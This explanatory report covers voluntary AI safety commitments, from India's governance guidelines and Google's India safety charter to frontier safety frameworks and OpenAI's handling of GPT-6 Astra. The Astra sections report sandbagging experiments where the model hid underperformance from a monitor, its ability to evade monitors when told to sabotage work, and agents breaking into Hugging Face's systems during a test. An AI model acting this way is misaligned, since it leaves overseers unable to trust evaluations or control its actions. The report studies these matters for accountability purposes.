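# Voluntary corporate AI safety commitments in India and elsewhere: how they are made, monitored and enforced

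## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will build, test or release artificial intelligence. Companies make these promises alone, in a policy on their own website, or together, usually because a government has asked. The first large set came in July 2023, when seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Companies have since signed similar pledges in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris.

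The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads India's AI policy, argued in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the country does not need a separate AI law for now and that existing laws and voluntary measures are sufficient. In February 2026, leading AI companies joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) described as a set of voluntary agreements.

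Companies make voluntary commitments in a few kinds of documents. A safety charter sets out one company's safety aims and activities, often for one country. Google published one for India in 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. A joint pledge is a set of commitments that several companies sign.

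### Where the promise stops and the law starts

One duty can take several legal forms. Suppose the duty is to tell the authorities about serious security incidents.

A duty in a statute, or in rules made under one, applies whether or not the company agrees to it. In India, for example, directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. Under a licence condition, a regulator lets a company operate only if it reports, and a company that stops reporting can lose its permission. MeitY advises Indian regulators to avoid licensing conditions for AI unless they are necessary.

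A contract creates a duty to a particular customer. For example, a government department buying a chatbot could require incident reporting in the purchase agreement and claim against the supplier for a breach. Under co-regulation, industry drafts or applies rules that the state can enforce. An industry body might write the incident reporting code, while a regulator approves it and penalises firms that ignore it.

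In a voluntary AI safety commitment, a company publicly promises to do something, such as report incidents. Usually nobody can go to court to enforce the promise, and the company can change it later.

A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences. MeitY lists misleading advertisements about the reliability of an AI service among the harms that India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers, so a company could in principle face legal action for a false safety claim, even though nothing obliged it to make the claim. A commitment can also become binding later. If a ministry buys only from companies that have signed a pledge, and copies the pledge into its contracts, those companies owe the ministry a contractual duty to keep it.

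### Three types and five conditions

The most useful Indian classification of these instruments is by Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who once led public policy for Google in India. It appears in a 2025 paper on AI self-regulation that he wrote for the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen experts. He discloses in the paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings. He sorts the instruments into three types, based on how large a part public authorities play and whether a statute backs the instrument.

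*Company principles* are rules that an organisation writes for itself, such as the responsible AI principles of the Indian technology firm Infosys. Government plays little or no part in them. Mohanty rates the pressure to comply as low, though customers and competitors may apply some.

He uses *voluntary commitments* to mean those that companies, governments and others develop together, such as the 2023 White House commitments. He rates the pressure on companies as low to medium, and thinks they are more likely to comply when a government helped develop the text.

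*Voluntary standards* are detailed technical documents from a standards body or regulator, which firms may adopt or ignore. An Indian example is a draft standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government technical body. The pressure on firms to adopt a standard depends on who issues it. Firms would take one from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, more seriously because of the bank's powers.

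Mohanty's middle category leaves out promises that a company makes on its own, which are voluntary commitments in the ordinary sense. It also goes beyond the ordinary sense by including the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which governments signed. Below, "voluntary commitment" means any promise of this kind that a company makes, alone or with others, and "joint pledge" means one that companies make together. MeitY's list in the Guidelines is close to Mohanty's but adds audits as a fourth type.

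He also sets five conditions that a scheme must meet to count as self-regulation:

1. **Voluntary participation.** Firms opt in. A government may offer incentives but may not use legal authority to compel them.
2. **No legal enforcement.** The scheme creates no rights or duties that a court would uphold, even if a ministry issued it as guidance under an existing law.
3. **Limited penalties.** Breach brings no civil or criminal penalty. It may bring expulsion from an industry body or other non-statutory measures.
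4. **Flexibility.** The measures fit the particular industry and the role of each firm, and can change as the technology does.
5. **Many stakeholders.** Industry leads, but government and civil society take part, which makes the scheme more credible.

The first four fit together well, but the fifth is awkward. Read strictly, it would exclude Mohanty's own first type, because a company that writes its principles internally consults only whom it wants to. It looks more like advice on how to self-regulate well than part of the definition of self-regulation. MeitY seems to have taken the same view. The Guidelines list optionality, flexibility, adaptability and the absence of legal enforcement or punishment as the essential features of voluntary measures, and do not mention who must be involved.

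The first condition does not always clearly hold either. Mohanty recommends that India make signing up a prerequisite for public contracts and certain grants. This would be an incentive for a large foreign developer, but hard to distinguish from compulsion for a start-up that depends on government work.

These definitions matter because Mohanty, who wrote them, later helped draft the Guidelines. MeitY set up the drafting committee in July 2025, and the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists him as a member. He told DW, the German broadcaster, that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures", in contrast to the EU's. His paper had argued that self-regulation is a complete approach in itself, not just a precursor to binding rules, but the Guidelines leave room to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures.

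MeitY released the Guidelines under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI in India. The Mission pays for training, computing capacity and a national data-sharing platform. Its Safe and Trusted AI pillar covers the safety work.

### Five questions to ask of any commitment

Whatever its type, a commitment's value to an outsider depends on how precise it is. A precise commitment specifies who is making it and for which products, what they will do, by when, what evidence will show that they did it, and what happens if they fail.

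Here are two invented promises to try them on. The first is "We invest in safety." The second is longer:

> From 1 January 2027, Company X will give India's AI Safety Institute 30 days to red-team each new frontier model before release, publish the institute's findings in the model's system card on release day, and keep the model off the Indian market until the company has done both.

The second promise needs some vocabulary.

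A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The exact wording affects which models a commitment covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

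*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers might try to get a chatbot to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. MeitY's glossary uses the older cybersecurity meaning, a simulated attack on an organisation and its information systems, so a careful company specifies in its promise whether testers will attack its model or its network.

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added.

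An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed body that tests AI systems and researches their risks. India's institute is under the IndiaAI Mission and is tasked with research, drafting standards and safety testing. Mohanty thought it should begin with this kind of work and not make or enforce rules.

With that, the two promises compare as follows.

| Question | "We invest in safety" | Company X's promise |
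|---|---|---|
| Who, and for which products? | "We" could mean the parent company or its Indian subsidiary; no product named | Company X, for each new frontier model |
| To do what? | Spend something; any sum above zero would do | Give the institute 30 days with the model, then publish its findings |
| By when? | No date | From 1 January 2027, before each release |
| What evidence? | None offered | The system card, which the institute can compare with its own findings |
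| What if it fails? | Nothing stated | The model stays off the Indian market |

The company behind the vague sentence may well spend heavily on safety, but the sentence would be false only if the company spent nothing.

Company X's promise is checkable but not strong. If the institute found that the model readily helped with biological weapons, Company X could publish that finding and release the model the same day without breaking its promise. It could also avoid the promise by deciding that its next model does not count as a frontier model. If it did break the promise, it would have to impose the penalty on itself.

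Most real pledges fall between the two. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments, as written, gave no definite way to tell whether a company had done enough. In one passage, companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is unclear what would count as failing to do so. To score the signatories, the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They recommend that future commitments state the specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, which would answer the second and fourth questions in the text itself.

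Some details of a voluntary commitment may be settled only after companies sign it. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, signatories should monitor their models with internal controls, put an internal team in charge of those controls, bring in an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Dates for some of these steps came only on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee's first review, saying they "will aim" for the January date. The accord is not legally enforceable,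 according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023:** Eight more companies, among them IBM and Nvidia, join the White House commitments.
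- **September 2023:** Canada publishes a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI.
- **October 2023:** The G7 countries publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of their Hiroshima process.
- **May 2024:** Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- **July 2024:** Apple joins the 2023 White House commitments.
- **September 2024:** The White House secures separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse.
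- **2025:** Google publishes its safety charter for India.
- **19 February 2026:** Companies announce the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments; The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among them.
- **29 September 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and promise shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported.
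- **3 December 2026:** The accord's signatories and US officials set the first deadlines for carrying it out.

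## What does a company's safety charter promise?

Google unveiled its Safety Charter for India on 17 June 2025, at its Safer with Google India Summit in New Delhi. Two vice-presidents, Heather Adkins and Preeti Lobana, set out its contents in a blog post, *Google's Safety Charter for India's AI-led Transformation* (2025). They call the charter a blueprint, which suggests plans, but most of it describes things Google had already done.

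The first of the charter's three parts, on fraud, is the longest. It opens with the losses from scams on UPI, India's instant payment system, which reportedly cost people ₹1,087 crore in 2024 (a crore is 10 million). Google then lists results for its products. Its search engine catches 20 times more scam pages than before. Google Pay has shown 41 million warnings about suspected scam payments. Play Protect, the security scanner on Android phones, has blocked nearly 60 million attempts to install high-risk apps in India. In 2024 Google also removed 247 million ads and suspended 2.9 million accounts. Inc42's *Google Launches Safety Charter To Protect Indians From Online Fraud, Deepfakes* gives these as figures for India. Google's DigiKavach campaign, which teaches people to recognise scams, has reached 177 million people.

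The cybersecurity part mostly covers research and grants. A Google AI agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database software. Google's charitable arm is giving US$5 million to The Asia Foundation, on top of an earlier $15 million, partly to pilot more than ten cybersecurity clinics. Google is also working with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras on cryptography that could withstand quantum computers.

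In the charter, "safety" mostly means protecting people from criminals, with AI as one of the tools. Only the last part, four bullet points on responsible AI, deals with how Google's own models behave. Google says that it red-teams its models, partly by having AI agents compete against each other. It puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into AI-generated content, and it tests its language models in 29 Indic languages. Adkins and Lobana give no test results and no level of danger at which Google would hold a model back. Google explained in a report to the OECD that it keeps its capability thresholds in a separate Frontier Safety Framework.

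### How much of it is a promise?

The statements in the charter fall into four groups, and they differ in what it would take to prove Google wrong.

| Kind of statement | Examples | What would show it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Past activity | 60 million blocked installations; 247 million removed ads | A wrong count |
| Current practice | Red-teaming; labels on synthetic images in search | Evidence that Google doesn't do it now; Google sets no period for which it will continue |
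| Spending | US$5 million for The Asia Foundation | The money not arriving |
| Future promise | Awareness work with the national cybercrime centre "over the next couple of months"; sharing expertise | No awareness work by the autumn of 2025; for sharing expertise, almost nothing |

The first two groups take up nearly all of the text. The awareness work comes closest to a promise with a deadline, but Google doesn't specify how many people it will reach or what they will learn.

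Of the five questions to ask of any commitment, the charter clearly answers only who is acting and in which products. The evidence is Google's own counts. Adkins and Lobana do not name an outside checker or any consequence if Google falls short.

Google had made a better promise eight months earlier, in October 2024. Its *Making investments in Online Safety, Skill Development and Green Energy* included a plan to establish a safety engineering centre in India in 2025. Anyone could check whether Google kept that promise, because it specified a facility and a year. The centre opened in Hyderabad on 18 June 2025.

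### What 60 million blocked installations show

The charter's most striking claim about India is the number of installations blocked, and Google has published enough about the blocking feature for outsiders to see what that number measures.

*Sideloading* means installing an app from outside an official app store, for example from a link in a message. Play Protect automatically blocks an app sideloaded from a browser, messaging app or file manager if the app declares any of four permissions, according to *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India* (Liderman, 2024). The four permissions are receiving text messages, reading text messages, reading notifications, and using Android's accessibility tools. Fraudsters abuse them to intercept one-time passwords and spy on the screen.

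So an app counts as "high-risk" if it comes from a risky source and requests a risky permission, even if nobody has found anything malicious in it.

Google's reason for the rule is that over 95 percent of installations of the major fraud malware it analysed came from sideloading. That is a good reason to watch sideloaded apps, but it doesn't show what share of them are malware. Suppose there are 100 malicious installations, 95 of them by sideloading, while ordinary users sideload 400 harmless apps that need the same permissions. Google's 95 percent figure would be correct, but about four in five of the 495 installations the rule blocked would be harmless.

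These numbers are invented, and the real share of harmless apps may be far lower, though it is unlikely to be zero. Google's guidance for developers lists legitimate uses of the same permissions, such as backing up text messages, passing notifications to a fitness device, and helping people with impaired vision use their phones. The rule can also block a company's in-house apps if staff sideload them, according to Bayton's *What is enhanced fraud protection, and can it block enterprise apps?* Developers can appeal against a block, but the charter doesn't include the number who did or the number who won, which a checker would want to know.

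The fraud that got through is harder to count. This rule doesn't cover apps from Google's own Play Store. In July 2026, police in Hyderabad registered a negligence case against Google India's nodal officer after an employee of a state-owned defence company allegedly downloaded a fake trading app from the Play Store and lost ₹795,000 through it, according to Free Press Journal's *Google India Nodal Officer Booked After Defence PSU Employee Loses ₹7.95 Lakh* (2026). One allegation is little evidence of how common such apps are, but the number of blocked sideloads doesn't measure that either. The rule also can't stop a scammer who persuades someone over the phone to transfer money, with no app involved.

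Then there is the count itself, which Google has published three times:

| Date of figure | Blocked attempts | Devices | Different apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 13.9 million | 3.2 million | over 309,000 |
| June 2025 (the charter) | nearly 60 million | over 13 million | over 220,000 |
| November 2025 | over 115 million | not given | not given |

The January figures are from Mitra (2025), in *Safer Internet Day 2025*, and the November figure is from Kotsovinos (2025), in *Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts*. A running total of different apps shouldn't fall, but this one dropped by almost a third between January and June. Adkins and Lobana don't explain the drop, but Google may have changed how it tells one app from another, or corrected a mistake. The charter's figures also work out to between four and five attempts per device, so 60 million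 attempts represent far fewer than 60 million people saved from fraud.

Google was once well placed to measure the actual effect, because the pilot had reached 50 percent coverage in India by 21 January 2025. If Google chose the phones more or less at random, it could have compared fraud reports from people with and without the feature, which would have been much better evidence than a count of blocks. Mitra gives the coverage figure but no such comparison.

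An outside body can also help. Google piloted the feature in Singapore before India, with the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore as its partner. Singapore's government tested the feature, and Google said it would monitor the results with the agency, according to 9to5Google. When Google announced the Indian pilot, Liderman quoted support from HDFC Bank and a fintech association but named no public body with a similar role.

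### The payment warnings

Sources give different periods for the figure of 41 million payment warnings. Google was already using it at an event on 3 October 2024, as a total since the previous year, according to TelecomLive's *Google claims it averted scams worth Rs 13,000 cr, relayed 41mn warnings* (2024). The charter repeated it eight months later without any dates. In December 2025, Bulusu's *Google Pay* (2025) gave 41 million as the number of warnings since October 2024.

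Someone probably copied an old figure and gave it a new starting date, though Google Pay might have happened to show the same number of warnings again over the following fourteen months. Only a month before, Kotsovinos had put the rate at over 1 million a week. If that rate held, the total for the period would be about 60 million, and Google was probably understating its work. This looks more like carelessness than exaggeration, but it suggests that nobody outside the company was checking.

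At the launch, Google also claimed that Google Pay had averted ₹13,000 crore of fraud during 2024, according to The Tribune's *Google steps up fight against online, AI fraud, deepfakes*. That is about twelve times the UPI fraud losses that Google cites for the whole country that year. The claim could be true, since a good filter stops far more fraud than it lets through. But people cancel payments for many reasons, so anyone checking the claim would need to know how Google decides that a stopped payment would have been fraudulent.

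### What a charter is for

A safety charter can be useful even if it promises little, for example by informing people. A user whose phone blocks an app from being installed can find out that the block is deliberate, although a campaign like DigiKavach probably reaches many more people than a corporate blog post.

Coordination is probably a more important function. When a victim complains to the police, Google can't see the complaint and the police can't see Google Pay's data on the recipient's account. Google Pay joined the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal in 2024, and Google set up a team to respond to fraud complaints from it. The charter lists the public bodies Google works with, including the home ministry, the telecoms department and the securities regulator, so a bank or police force can see which channels exist and ask to join them. By November 2025 Google had also worked with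 the Reserve Bank of India on a public list of authorised lending apps, which makes it easier to spot fake ones.

A charter can also set priorities inside the company. Adkins and Lobana describe the Hyderabad centre as the place where the charter's commitments become "tangible solutions". On the centre's website, Google describes the centre's aims and introduces seven executives, including the head of security sales for India. The website has no targets or schedule for reporting progress, and neither text shows which part of the charter staff in Hyderabad should work on first.

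Finally, a charter can help win the trust of government. Telangana's chief minister and IT minister inaugurated the Hyderabad centre, and Lobana spoke at the summit about trust as the foundation of India's digital economy. A company that prefers voluntary measures to a new law has an interest in showing that it already takes some, though there is no evidence that the charter influenced MeitY's Guidelines, which came out five months later.

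### Useful, or just publicity?

The best argument for the charter is that the protections it describes don't depend on whether anyone can enforce it. If only one in ten of the installations that Play Protect blocked was malicious, it still stopped about 6 million malicious installations without a court order.

Publishing numbers also exposes a company to criticism, and in principle to legal action if the numbers mislead consumers. Outsiders noticed the shrinking count of apps and the recycled payment warnings only because Google kept publishing figures they could compare. In his paper on self-regulation, Mohanty wants companies to make up for the lack of legal enforcement with measures such as transparency reports, voluntary audits and monitoring of their industry peers. Google's charter is a weak transparency report, but it could become a decent one if Google published the same figures every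 year, with the same definitions, and explained any changes.

The first reason to see the charter as publicity is that little in it was new. Google had announced the payment warnings in October 2024, DigiKavach's reach in February 2025 and the removed ads about two months before the launch. The charter put them together under a new name, and the press treated them as news. Storyboard18's *Google unveils Safety Charter for India's AI-led transformation* (2025) put the blocked apps and the payment warnings directly under its headline. The Tribune reported that impersonation attacks on customer service had fallen by over 80 percent and those on government sites by over 70 percent, but did not mention that the charter gives these as worldwide figures.

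The charter is better described as publicity, because Google could have switched off the scanner and the payment warnings the following week and broken almost nothing in it. Google did build both products, though, and they very likely protect people.

### What came next

The November 2025 update was better in some ways. Kotsovinos dropped the phrase "high-risk" and described the blocked apps as sideloaded apps that use permissions "frequently abused for financial fraud", which is what the rule detects. He also gave a date, December 2025, for a promise to bring an online safety programme for parents and teachers to India.

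The most useful news on responsible AI was a plan to develop a Hindi version of AILuminate, a benchmark for testing the safety of AI models. The charter has nothing comparable. Google is working on the Hindi version with MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. The test isn't fully independent because Google is helping to design it, but a shared benchmark would let outsiders compare Google's models with others in a language that hundreds of millions of Indians speak.

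Google's *Building the safety foundations for India's agentic future* (2026), the July follow-up, is aimed at software developers. It refers back to the charter as a commitment to building trust, but gives no new figures for blocked apps or payment warnings. It focuses instead on AI agents, programs that can use tools and act on their own. Google was giving its cybersecurity agent, Sec-Gemini v3, to selected testers, including the online retailer Flipkart. It also announced research with IIT Delhi on detecting scams early, and a payment protocol to secure purchases under $100 that agents make for people.

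Google argues in the same post that safety is good for business, citing STAN, an Indian gaming and social platform that used Google's Gemini models to moderate audio. STAN's moderation covered 14 times as much, errors fell by 90 percent and user retention rose by 23 percent. The retention figure is weak evidence because Google doesn't explain how it separated the effect of moderation from other reasons people might stay on the platform.

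The easiest item to check is CAPSEM, a tool that runs each AI agent inside its own virtual machine and keeps passwords and other credentials out of the agent's reach. Google claims that if someone hijacks the agent, the wider system "remains fully protected". That is a very strong claim, but Google is releasing the code, so security researchers can try to break the tool without needing Google's permission or relying on its figures.

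Google could also have included more dates in its charter. In April 2026 it announced a similar package in Malaysia, with the same blocking rule, work on digital literacy and a US$5 million grant (Chee, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Enhanced Fraud Protection Features Within Google Play Protect*). Google also said that by 2027 every app on certified Android devices there must come from a verified developer. Once that date arrives, anyone in Malaysia with a certified Android phone can check whether Google met this commitment by trying to install an app from an unverified developer.

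## How do frontier safety frameworks work?

Frontier safety frameworks are sets of if-then rules that include the danger levels Google left out of its India charter. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company must have particular safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the worst cases, before developing it further.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the same month that companies at the Seoul summit promised to write such documents. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and was still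 applying that version in September 2026.

### Naming a danger and setting a threshold

A company starts by choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tracks a danger only if it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also have a plausible route to that harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability that would enable it. The harm must be one that people could not cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

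That is a high bar, and most of the harms in Google's India charter, such as payment scams, fall far below it. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules. These frameworks therefore won't protect Indian voters from deepfakes.

Next, the company sets a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each danger:

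| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
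| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

These thresholds are described in words, and people can disagree about whether a model meets them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rewrite, called the High cyber threshold vague and raised the concern that AI could give human hackers an enormous boost before it "automated" anything. It also said that the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI concluded that a model had reached the Critical threshold.

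Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in an update to its post on the previous version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic built its older policy around AI Safety Levels, which are sets of technical and operational protections. Its current policy covers them in an appendix, and the main chapters cover a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

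### Testing the model

Companies rely on indirect tests because no test can directly measure whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It can then order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and it treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities because a determined user may later get it to do more.

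The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much results can depend on scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests for the High threshold. On one, which had 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert mark of 80. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. With this adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

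That decision was cautious, but it was still a matter of judgement. Setting the marks also involves guesswork. In the same system card, OpenAI replaced most of its tests for the Critical biology threshold. It set the marks for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that this was difficult. Astra stayed below all of these marks.

A capable model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it cheated on its real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably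 detect sandbagging if Astra tried it. This is a serious problem for a framework whose other rules all depend on the test results.

### Safeguards, the decision and the record

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them while it is developing the model, even if it doesn't plan to release it. Some safeguards protect against people who misuse the model. For example, the model can refuse requests, monitors can catch abuse, and OpenAI can allow only users it trusts to access the model. Other safeguards protect against a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to. For example, OpenAI can cut the model off from the internet or have another AI system monitor it.

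They must all "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". The critic of the 2025 rewrite complained that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

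OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and safeguard plans and makes a recommendation. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

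Finally, for major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release the model. For models above the High threshold, it adds information about the safeguards. It may leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property. Employees, but not the public, can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation.

Changes to the framework take the same route as a release. The advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides, so the people whom the framework is meant to restrain can also rewrite it. The three companies compare as follows:

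| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025) |
| Danger levels | AI Safety Levels, now in an appendix | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | High and Critical |
| Check on management | A trust can request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Mostly internal judgement | The board can reverse decisions |
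| Pace of revision | Version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months | Four versions in two years | One major rewrite since 2023 |

The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Anthropic gave it the powers over outside review in April 2026, along with a right to regular briefings. This is the strongest of the three checks on paper because the trust can have people outside the company examine reports, but it can't use this power to stop a release. Google's arrangements are the hardest to assess. A review of the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds and a stricter security standard but called the new governance section thin. It found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

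### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best test so far of what a framework does when a model reaches its highest threshold. In July 2026, in an incident unrelated to Astra, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening security around its own research, and was still doing so when the first worrying results for Astra came in.

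On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The framework requires extra safeguards during development even if OpenAI only expects a model to reach Critical. OpenAI had to judge for itself what those safeguards should be. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls and let the rest continue.

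OpenAI also told the public the day after it reached this conclusion. This went beyond its commitment to publish findings, which covered only major releases.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many Astra projects remained paused, but some training and testing continued under the stricter controls.

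OpenAI's two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident. No rule in the framework set how long the pause should last, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September, four days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. That result is weaker than it looks, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

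Human experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The threshold requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems, or to invent and carry out new kinds of attack. OpenAI had to judge whether the browser, the operating system and the other results amounted to "many". It could have argued that they didn't and released Astra as a High model with fewer obligations, so its judgement went against its commercial interest.

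The designation triggered the framework's most definite rule, which says that for a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it made the designation.

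OpenAI probably did not break its rule on a literal reading. It had put new security requirements in place before it restarted the large run, and its September post said that safeguards for such a model must stop attackers from using Astra to develop new exploits or carry out whole attacks, and must quickly catch and contain the model if it acts without permission. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, or to have anyone else agree that it is adequate. But OpenAI wrote the standard while it was preparing a product that had to meet it. An outsider who read the framework in July could not have predicted whether OpenAI would shelve a Critical model for a year or release it within a month.

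OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, as the framework required. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to stop the attempts that get past the model, about one in twelve. The company also recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did.

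In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its Astra model, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to sabotage its work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found abilities that could help Astra escape monitoring, though it had limited time and did not test whether the model would succeed. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and its framework has no rule about how much a reduced ability to monitor a model should count.

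OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra was meant to be brief for most of the model's abilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". Only the most advanced cyber abilities stayed with a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

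OpenAI published the system card on the same day as the model, so outsiders could examine its reasoning only after it had made the decision. Six days later, it added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. To its credit, OpenAI keeps a public log of such changes.

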